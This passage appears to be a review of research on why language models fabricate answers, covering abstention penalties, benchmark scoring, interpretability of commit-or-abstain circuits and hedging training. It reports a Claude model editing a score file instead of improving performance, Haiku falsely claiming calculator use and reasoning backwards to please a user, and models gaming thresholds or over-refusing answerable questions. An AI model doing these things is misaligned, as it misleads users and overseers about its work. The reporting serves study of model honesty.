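Naboulsi also trained a program to choose between answers based on surface features of their citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It chose the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A hurried human rater might well do the same. Grading of this kind seems closer to what happens with invented quotations than a right-or-wrong test does, since a rater who reads an essay may never look up its sources.

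But a model that has learned to follow instructions will also supply more citations when asked, and some will be false. Naboulsi expected the increase to be largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it wasn't. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" a result of the reward, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, made that kind of change on puzzles and mathematics rather than citations. They gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for an error, and varied only the penalty. On logic puzzles, a small model trained without a penalty almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With a penalty of 1, it was wrong less than 2% of the time and abstained on 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones.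 As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, a larger model's error rate on competition mathematics fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, and it abstained on 34% of the problems.

This is good evidence that the reward controls guessing in small models on problems with one checkable answer, but weaker evidence about quotations, where the reward depends on someone judging the whole text.

### Telling a model about the penalty

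Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether models respond to such a penalty by telling eleven leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains scores 0.

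These models, which include Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the newest. The result also doesn't refute the proposal, which aims to change what developers train for. But it does mean a sentence about penalties may do little for someone using a model that wasn't trained with such sentences.

Doubt can still influence whether a model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that when GPT-4o could abstain, its confidence, measured from token probabilities, was a far better predictor of whether it answered than the question's difficulty was. The models in the penalty test may therefore have had usable estimates of their chances of being right without routinely weighing them against the penalty for a wrong answer.

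The first attempt to train that habit failed. Wu and colleagues put a different threshold t in each training question and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1−t), but the model behaved much the same at every threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the training algorithm, which samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's spread. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and with a penalty of 9, they are 1 and −9. Both pairs become +1 and −1 after the subtraction and division, so the model gets the same training signal under either penalty.

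He and colleagues dropped the division and, as training went on, scaled down the largest penalties, which would otherwise have outweighed the rest. Their 4-billion-parameter model then abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still below the 90% that the highest threshold requires.

The method did much worse on obscure facts. On a checked version of SimpleQA, the 30-billion-parameter model trained this way could answer only 8% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 37 percentage points, about the same as for a model with ordinary training. It scored better than that model, mainly because it answered less often, but a model that refused every question would have scored better than both. It seems to have learned to be more cautious about such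 facts without learning which of its answers were likely to be right. Most fabricated details are more like these facts than like mathematics problems.

### Scoreboards in 2026

One widely used comparison of models has changed in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. According to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, the company added AA-Omniscience to its main index when it dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks. It dropped MMLU-Pro because models had become too good at it, not because the test rewarded guessing.

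The new scoring changes which models rank highest. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked xAI's Grok 4 first for accuracy, while Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. In the April 2026 standings from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but came third with a net score of 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26.

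There is less evidence that it has stopped the most knowledgeable models from guessing. A net score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones, so the score is presumably the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If so, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of the questions and abstained on only 6%. Later in the year, according to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 67% accuracy and a net score of 43, which implies errors on 24% and abstentions on 9%. Most of the difference between the two models comes from Claude Fable 5.1's greater knowledge.

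Other developers may have moved further. In the latest standings from Artificial Analysis, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. But a single test among many gives developers only a weak reason to change. In November 2026, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still called for calibration to become a standard part of benchmark reports.

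### What users want from an answer

Even if every benchmark changed, developers would still have to please their users. Much of the training after pretraining relies on people choosing between pairs of answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reviews evidence that these people often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and that programs trained on their choices learn the same preference. Language models used as judges also sometimes mark a fluent hallucination as correct.

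Karpowicz illustrates the choice a developer faces with a question about the outcome of trade talks. The model has learned that the talks took place but not how they ended. It can say so, which is honest but may irritate the user, or it can invent a 15% cut in tariffs, which is more satisfying as long as nobody checks it. A company whose model admits what it doesn't know could lose customers to one whose model invents an answer.

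I think this is the most serious doubt about the proposal, because it concerns money and a new scoring rule doesn't remove it. It applies less to work where the user has to deal with the errors. A curl maintainer who spent an afternoon investigating an invented function would probably have preferred "I couldn't find this in the code". The stated threshold could help, since a team could ask for 90% confidence in a security review and a best guess in a brainstorming session. This depends on models following the threshold, which they have so far done better in mathematics than on obscure facts.

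### Winning by refusing to answer

A scoring rule that rewards abstention can also reward models that abstain too much. In the Artificial Analysis standings that included Fable 5.1, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. It has only about a billion parameters and presumably declined almost every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that recognizing its limits can be easier for a small model. A model that can't understand Māori can decline every question in Māori, but a model with some ability in the language has to estimate how likely its answers are to be right.

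The net score handles this better than the hallucination rate, because a model that always abstains gets 0, while the leader at the time, GPT-6 Astra, scored 44. But 0 can still be a good score on a hard test. With a penalty of 1, a model that always abstained would have beaten both OpenAI models on SimpleQA. High penalties can also teach a model to always abstain, as happened with the puzzles Mohamadi and colleagues used when they raised the penalty to 20.

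Testing the same model at several thresholds makes this harder to exploit. At a threshold of 0, a blank earns nothing and a guess can only help, so a model that refuses everything would do badly. Publishing the shares of correct, wrong and unanswered questions, as with the SimpleQA figures, also lets readers apply the penalty that suits their work.

A developer could still train a model to be careful only when the question mentions a threshold. The model would do well on the new benchmarks but keep guessing for users who never mention one. OpenAI's tests with missing images are a reason to take this seriously, because its models got much better at them after closely related training and then much worse in a later version. Evaluators could check for this by asking the same questions with and without the instructions about the threshold and penalties, and comparing the number of wrong answers.

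## What happens inside a model that should have said it did not know

Incentives in training and grading help explain why models guess, but not what happens inside a model while it could still decline. Researchers with access to the model's activations can check whether anything in the network reflects that information is missing and, if so, investigate why the model answered anyway. Detectors that use only the finished text can't show this.

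A model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the total after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Researchers can read this total partway through to see what information it contains. If they alter it and the answer changes, that is better evidence that the model uses that information.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

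In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a network that approximates Haiku's calculations using 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others.

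When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him. The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user switch this group on, so Haiku seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names make the group more active. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

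Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this default refusal counter-intuitive. It probably comes from later training, because without the chat format Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", as expected of a model that has learned to continue text. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found features for known and unknown names in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They used the base model, before chat training, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have reused an existing mechanism for recognising names.

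Lindsey and colleagues tested their account by changing the features directly. When they boosted the known-answer features during the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical". Their account suggests that activating the unfamiliar-name features would make Haiku decline the Jordan question, but it didn't. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

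### A familiar name without the facts

Haiku also made a mistake that the researchers had not induced. They asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their team, it declined to answer.

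Several of the features for known people and known answers were active in the Karpathy case, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features, and enough suppression made Haiku decline to answer. Haiku had apparently recognised the name and answered as if it also knew the papers. A famous paper from Karpathy's field was then a plausible guess.

A familiar name is usually a fair sign that a model knows something about the person, but it is weak evidence that the model knows any particular fact. Models would therefore be most likely to fabricate when they have partial knowledge of a subject. Something similar might happen in the login review, where the model is familiar with security policies and session fixation but doesn't have this company's files. This is speculation, because Lindsey and colleagues traced questions about people, not missing attachments.

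They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are the successes. The Batkin and Karpathy cases show that such a mechanism exists in one model, but not how many fabrications it causes.

### Measuring the choice to answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and declining in a much larger number of cases. They measured it just before the model produces its first token. At that point every possible token has a raw score, called a logit, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", "Insufficient" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and counted all other tokens as the start of an answer. They then defined a margin for each question x:

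Δ(x) = z(c\*) − z(a\*)

The margin is z(c\*) − z(a\*), where z is the logit, c\* is the highest-scoring token that begins an answer, and a\* is the highest-scoring token that begins a refusal. If the margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so raising e to the margin gives the odds of c\* over a\*. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the top answering token about 26 times as likely as the top refusing one (e^3.25).

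The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Half of the questions had no answer. The rates below are averages over the ten models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Benchmark | Why a question has no answer | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows, as with an unsolved problem or a future event | 33% | 24% |
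| SQuAD 2.0 | The accompanying passage doesn't contain it | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | The benchmark removes a document needed to work it out | 10% | 42% |
| All three | | 27% | 29% |

These rates depend only on the sign of the margin, but it matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The margin also separated the two kinds of question fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.811. This means that if we pick one answerable and one unanswerable question at random, the margin is higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. Something in the models therefore responds to the missing information and lowers the margin on unanswerable questions. In 27% of cases, the margin doesn't fall below zero, and the model answers.

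The 10% on MuSiQue, the closest of the three to a lost file, is only partly encouraging, because the models also declined 42% of the MuSiQue questions they had enough material to answer, and Llama 3.1 8B declined 74%. Much of this seems to come from a general tendency not to answer questions that need several documents.

### Early pushes and late corrections

To find out which parts of the network set the margin, Nguyen and colleagues added an adjustable control to each of 72 to 87 candidate parts per model that could leave the part's output unchanged, reduce it, or remove it. The parts were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP sublayers, which process the information at each token.

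The researchers adjusted the valves to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated this twice, once with constant pressure to open every valve and once with constant pressure to close every valve. A valve on an unimportant part follows the pressure. If a valve stayed open despite the pressure to close, they called the part commitment-promoting, and if it stayed closed despite the pressure to open, they called it abstention-promoting. Together, these parts form what they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which includes a median of 5.2% of a model's parts, ranging from 2.0% to 11.8%.

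The parts of the model that promote committing to an answer tend to come earlier. Even on questions that the model correctly declined, the running total moved towards answering through roughly the first 80% of the layers before turning sharply towards declining. On questions that the model wrongly answered, the total kept moving towards answering until about 90% of the way through, then turned back too late and by too little for the model to decline.

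Strengthening the parts that promote abstention or commitment confirmed that they affect the choice, but it mostly replaced one error with another. When the researchers moderately amplified the abstention-promoting parts, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but declined 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%. Extreme amplification of the commitment-promoting parts nearly eliminated wrongful refusals, but amplifying the abstention-promoting parts just as strongly never came close to eliminating unsupported answers. That failure is the main evidence that the late correction is too weak.

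The names of the two groups oversimplify the results. The procedure classifies a part by whether it adds more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not by which way it pushes. In the paper's worked example, an "abstention-promoting" part pushes towards an answer on both. Removing the commitment-promoting parts turned 31.7% of cases from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, the opposite of what their name suggests. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so removing them damages that ability.

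### What a small classifier can recover

If the circuit contains information that the final choice fails to use, a separate program might be able to use it. Nguyen and colleagues measured how far each part of the circuit pushed the margin, and trained a small neural network to predict from those measurements whether a question is answerable. On held-out questions it was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. The same kind of classifier, trained on an equal number of randomly chosen parts outside the circuit, averaged about 69%.

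Most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. There were equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so an accuracy of 81.4% means that unsupported answers fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. Fabrication therefore fell by about 5 points, much less than the 12.2-point gain in accuracy. The developer could reduce it further with a stricter threshold, but some of the needless refusals would return.

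The information is also available outside the circuit. On these questions, HaMI, an existing detector that reads the model's full activations, averaged about 79%. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, averaged 55%, barely better than guessing.

The classifier also worked on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on, beating the sign of the margin for all twelve models by an average of 6.9 points. This makes it less likely that the classifier had learned only the quirks of particular question sets. But the main comparison doesn't include a program that reads only the question. Some KUQ questions ask about the future, for instance, and such a program might recognize them from their wording alone, without using the model's activations.

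### Reading the model or reading the question

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something about a model's answer from its activations. A probe can score well on questions about 2025 by detecting the year, which is stated in the question. Kazei therefore counts only the improvement over the best of four classifiers that use the question's wording and features such as its subject, but not the model's activations.

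Kazei tested three small models on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, and examined Qwen3-1.7B most closely. Some questions were about well-known facts, some about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and some about events after the training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B got 30% right, refused 19% and gave a wrong answer to 51%.

The probe could predict from Qwen's activations, before the first token, whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly. It was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that did not use the activations, and 16.3 points more accurate in Gemma 2 2B. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the choice can be detected inside the model before it writes anything.

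Predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct was much harder. Using its activations improved on predictions made from the question alone by at most 3 points, which was within the noise. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, activations added 24.9 points to predictions of correctness for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B. Size therefore doesn't explain the gap. Kazei points out that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen and Gemma describe nothing similar.

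Models differ in how much doubt can be found inside them. In Qwen3-1.7B, researchers can see that a refusal is coming but can barely tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Which response is the default?

Kazei's results for Qwen contradict Anthropic's account of Haiku. Qwen refused only questions about events after its training data ended. It answered every obscure question about earlier events and got two-thirds wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. Qwen seems to answer by default and to refuse mainly when a date in the question suggests that it should.

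Kazei also searched a set of 32,768 features from Qwen for one that marks invented answers. One feature clearly marked the usual opening of a refusal, but the features most associated with wrong answers were about topics and phrasing. The full set captures only about half of the variation in Qwen's activations, so a marker could exist outside it. If no marker exists, an invented answer may just be an ordinary attempt to answer in which the fact is missing.

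Both accounts could be right about their own models. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly, which is closer to Haiku's behaviour. Kazei suggests that training after pretraining sets the default. Haiku's pickleball answer fits this too, since Haiku guessed in plain text and declined in conversation. Nguyen and colleagues saw all ten of their models move gradually towards answering, which looks more like Qwen's default than Haiku's, though they measured it differently.

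### Pushing a model towards refusal

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) looked for doubt as a direction, meaning a particular shift in a model's activations when it should decline to answer. They wrote closely matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*. Over 64 pairs, they averaged the activations for each type of question and subtracted one average from the other. They did the same for clear and ambiguous questions, and for harmless and harmful requests.

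Adding one of these directions to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made it decline more often, and subtracting it made it decline less often. The researchers asked the model when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, without saying which one. It first answered that Senator Robert S. Dole introduced one in 1940, when Dole was a teenager. It asked which bill the user meant after the researchers added the ambiguity direction.

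The three directions overlap slightly. Their cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, were between 0.09 and 0.19. Unrelated directions in a network of this size would typically score within about 0.02 of zero. The overlap was enough for one intervention to cause a fabrication. When the researchers asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall such a character. After they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it invented an actress, Emily Lacey, wrote "Let me verify", and repeated the name without checking it. Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests might therefore make it fabricate more, though this example comes from altering activations, not from training.

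Kazei's experiments suggest that such a direction controls how a response begins, and may have little to do with whether the model has the fact. Three quite different directions, 50 to 81 degrees apart, all made Qwen begin its answers like a refusal. Pushing Qwen's activations strongly along the first direction produced such an opening for 97% of the questions Qwen had answered wrongly, but only 30% of the responses ended as refusals. In the rest, the model started with a phrase like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer anyway. Forcing it to start with those words, without changing its activations, worked about as well.

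### From the first token to line 142

Nguyen and colleagues found that when models choose their own opening, it usually matches the rest of the answer. But the questions in these studies are short and most have a one-line answer, which makes the findings hard to apply to long reports. The login review starts with "High severity", and the invented line number comes shortly after. A low margin at the first token might have predicted that the model should decline the whole task. It would be of little help if the model had received the module but not the policy, because the right response would then begin normally and admit the gap later.

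Even on short answers, the list of refusal tokens can misclassify responses. A review that begins "I found a session fixation flaw" starts with "I", so the margin would count it as a refusal. Kazei's Qwen model nearly always began its refusals with "As", which isn't on the list, so those refusals would count as answers. The list suits the benchmarks Nguyen and colleagues built it for, but it would need changes for security reports.

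Declining also becomes harder in the middle of a sentence, for example after the model has written "On line". When Lindsey and colleagues tricked Haiku into starting a dangerous answer, it broke off only at the start of the next sentence, and asking it not to use punctuation delayed the refusal. Refusing a harmful request differs from admitting ignorance, but if grammar has the same effect on both, a model that has written "line 142" would be most likely to correct itself after the full stop.

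Most of the evidence also comes from small open models. Nguyen and colleagues extended their classifier to two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and the other two studies from 2026 used models with at most about 4 billion. The models people use for security reviews in late 2026 are far more capable and were trained differently. They may have a stronger signal that information is missing, or use that signal better.

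### An ordinary error

Evidence from inside models bears on the dispute over what to call an invented detail. In *Just noise in the neurons*, von Csefalvay objects to "hallucination" because a language model has no senses that could go wrong. On this view, a false statement is no more mysterious than a regression model missing the correct value. The Karpathy answer fits this description well. A mechanism that usually separates known from unknown people gave the wrong result, and the model then made a reasonable guess.

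The comparison with a regression model works less well when a language model also misreports where its answer came from. A regression model that predicts the wrong house price outputs only the price, with no claim about its sources. The login review gives a wrong line number and also presents the policy as something the model has read. Calling this an honest error suggests that the model was trying to report what was in the file and failed, but there was no file.

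### Indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In a 2024 paper, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense, even when it is true, because the system is designed to produce plausible text. "Soft" bullshit, in their terms, requires only indifference to truth, while "hard" bullshit also involves misleading people about what the speaker is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, and think that whether it produces the hard kind depends on whether it has intentions.

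When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. They found no sign of any calculation in its activations, and they call what it did bullshitting, in Frankfurt's sense. In a related test, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku worked backwards and gave a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the cosine Haiku gave changed to match. Their method could have missed a real calculation in the first test, but the second result is hard to explain if Haiku was trying to find the cosine.

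The description is harder to apply to everything a model writes. If models were wholly indifferent to whether they had an answer, the margin would not depend on whether a question was answerable, and Haiku would not treat Batkin and Jordan differently. A model with the right file in its context can also copy from it accurately. Defenders of the term could reply that models are responding to familiar names and available text, which can lead to true answers without any concern for truth. Kazei's results give this reply some support, because Qwen's activations showed little about whether an answer was correct.

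Critics can also object that if a correct quotation and an invented one are both bullshit, the term doesn't help explain why the model copied one and invented the other. For the login review, indifference still seems a better description than error, because nothing about the real file affected the line number. But nobody has looked inside a model in such a case for a sign that the attachment was missing, and a strong sign would count against that description.

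### A known falsehood

A fabrication is a lie only if the model represents the statement as false and makes it anyway in order to mislead. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case that comes close. In pre-release tests, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. Anthropic examined the model's activations with a method that looks for patterns that make a particular word more likely later in the text. A pattern for "realistic" was active in the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, and one for "manipulation" was active as it typed the false values.

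Anthropic thinks the second word probably reflects an intention to make the data look plausible. But it might only describe what the model was writing, since a reader of the same text could think of both words without planning to deceive anyone. The case is a single example from Anthropic's own model. In an outside commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the paper's findings on an open model. His replication makes the method more credible but doesn't show what the two words meant in this case.

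Most invented facts give less reason to suspect a lie. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* points out that lying requires knowing the truth, and that models acting deceptively often seem unaware of it. For the invented actress, the intervention changed the written reasoning along with the answer, so the text contained no sign that the model still treated her as unknown. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could often recognise their own false claims when researchers presented the claims separately, but this doesn't establish that the models had recognised them as false while writing them.

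Anthropic also found that Claude can recall simple facts without the patterns its method detects, which seem to matter mainly for reasoning in several steps. A birthday might therefore not show up in those patterns, whether Claude recalled it or invented it. An invented policy clause would be a better test. Researchers could withhold the policy file, wait for the model to write "Section 4.3 of the policy reads", and check whether a pattern for "fake" or "missing" is active then. They would also need to run the same request with the file attached, because a security review may activate those patterns anyway.

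## Training and prompting models to state their doubt

Some of a model's doubt can be measured from its probabilities, repeated answers and activations, but its text expresses little of it. Developers can prompt or train a model to hedge, but hedges are useful only if they apply to the doubtful claims and not the sound ones.

### One disclaimer for two claims

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call a hedge faithful if its strength matches the model's internal uncertainty about that answer. "I am confident" then means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means it might well give a conflicting one. Neither phrase guarantees that the answer is true, so a model can hedge faithfully without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

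Suppose that in the login example the code arrived but the policy didn't, and the model writes:

> On line 142, `validate_login()` keeps the old session identifier after a successful login. Section 4.3 of the policy forbids this.

The developer repeats the request many times. Every review is consistent with the first sentence, but only one in ten is consistent with the second, about section 4.3. The model's internal confidence is therefore 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Both sentences sound certain, so each has a decisiveness of 1. The faithfulness score is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence, which is 1 − (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55.

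Suppose the model now adds "This review may contain errors" at the end. If that lowers the decisiveness of both sentences to 0.7, the gaps become 0.3 and 0.6, and the score is still 0.55. A stronger disclaimer that lowers both to 0.4 also gives 0.55, because the gap for the real line number grows by as much as the gap for the invented section number shrinks. The score reaches 1 only if the model leaves the first sentence unchanged and hedges the second, for example with "I don't have the policy, so the section number is a guess".

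A blanket disclaimer can be correct on average. Yona and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help readers find the 40% of answers that are wrong.

### How models hedge by default

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found that five open models gave 75% of their wrong answers without a hedge. They asked each model 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once without naming the person or thing in question. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for instance, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge was only a modest sign of error, and unhedged answers were still unreliable.

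The incomplete questions are a reasonable proxy for a missing attachment. In 34% of cases, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer. In the rest, they picked a chief and answered, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the full questions. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22% of those to the full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 6% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption.

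A model's confidence when it writes "probably" or "possibly" can vary with the questions it is answering. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* measured the average internal confidence of 13 models in sentences containing a given phrase, across 11 sets of questions. For GPT-5, a phrase's average on one set was off by 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, when applied to new questions from the same set, and by 0.26 when applied to other sets.

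Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without it, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers can therefore learn more from whether such a model hedged than from which words it used.

Part of the problem seems to be that models struggle to choose words that match a likelihood. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, on describing predictions with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models were miscalibrated even when the prompt gave them the exact likelihood, and they did even worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was.

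### Telling a model to hedge

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to hedge when it is unsure. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They trained a small program on people's ratings of hedged sentences and used it to turn each answer's wording into a confidence score.

| Model | Calibration error, default → told to hedge | AUROC, default → told to hedge |
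|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.62 → 0.82 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.61 → 0.33 | 0.69 → 0.80 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 → 0.34 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 → 0.43 | 0.50 → 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the answers sound and how often they are right. AUROC measures how well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

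Claude Sonnet 4 could evidently identify its unreliable answers well enough to be useful, but it didn't flag them by default. A one-sentence instruction similarly stopped Claude Haiku from filling gaps in its reference material. GPT-5 barely responded to prompting, although Tao and colleagues found that its hedges became more accurate when it reasoned for longer. Developers can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another, and most users won't think to add one.

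### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge without being told. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), builds its training examples from the model's own answers:

1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, a program counts the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. This share is the model's confidence.
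3. A fixed table, based on research into how people understand such phrases, turns the confidence into words. Above 0.9 is "certain", 0.55 to 0.7 is "likely", 0.4 to 0.55 is "possible", and 0.1 or below is "impossible".
4. Another model works the phrase into the answer, or a template adds it at the end.
5. The original model trains on the hedged answers.

The method doesn't require correct answers, because it only tries to make the model's wording match how consistent its answers are. The study used 5,654 questions, mostly about who did or made something. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training a model took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

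They sorted answers into ten groups by internal confidence, averaged the faithfulness score within each group, and then averaged those ten averages. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.05 in the least confident group, 0.95 in the most confident group and 0.5 overall. Random hedging also gives 0.5, and a perfect match between stated and internal confidence gives 1. Without the grouping, a model that was sure of nearly everything could score well by never hedging.

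| Model | Default | Told to hedge | FUT, phrase worked in | FUT, phrase at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

By default, these models' wording was almost unrelated to their consistency, and telling them to hedge changed little. The gains from FUT held on two other sets of questions. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions and the version of FUT.

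The phrases at the bottom of the table are less convincing. With phrases from the table included, the 13-billion-parameter model described 54% of its test answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. The measure counts this as faithful, but the answer tells someone who wanted the director's name very little. The wording can also be too strong. If the flaw could be on any of 200 lines, "It is impossible that the flaw is on line 142" is an unsupported claim, and "I don't know which line" would be better.

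### Rewarding a model for judging itself

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) also uses agreement between samples as the target, but trains with rewards instead of examples. The model writes a confidence number after each sentence, and the reward is higher when the number is close to the measured agreement. Training also rewards correct answers and accurate predictions of correctness, which discourages the model from sacrificing accuracy for faithfulness.

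The new part is a second judgement. The model also predicts what share of its confidence numbers will turn out to be faithful, and the training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a response is more faithful than the average of the model's attempts at that question, the algorithm multiplies that part of its training signal by 1 + Z. For example, a model that predicts a score of 0.9 and achieves it gets a factor of 2, while one that predicts 0.9 but achieves 0.6 gets 1.91. Only above-average responses get this increase, so a model can't earn it by accurately predicting that it will do badly.

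In a separate step, another model uses a mapping to turn the numerical scores into hedging phrases. This step can be adapted to different readers without retraining the original model.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
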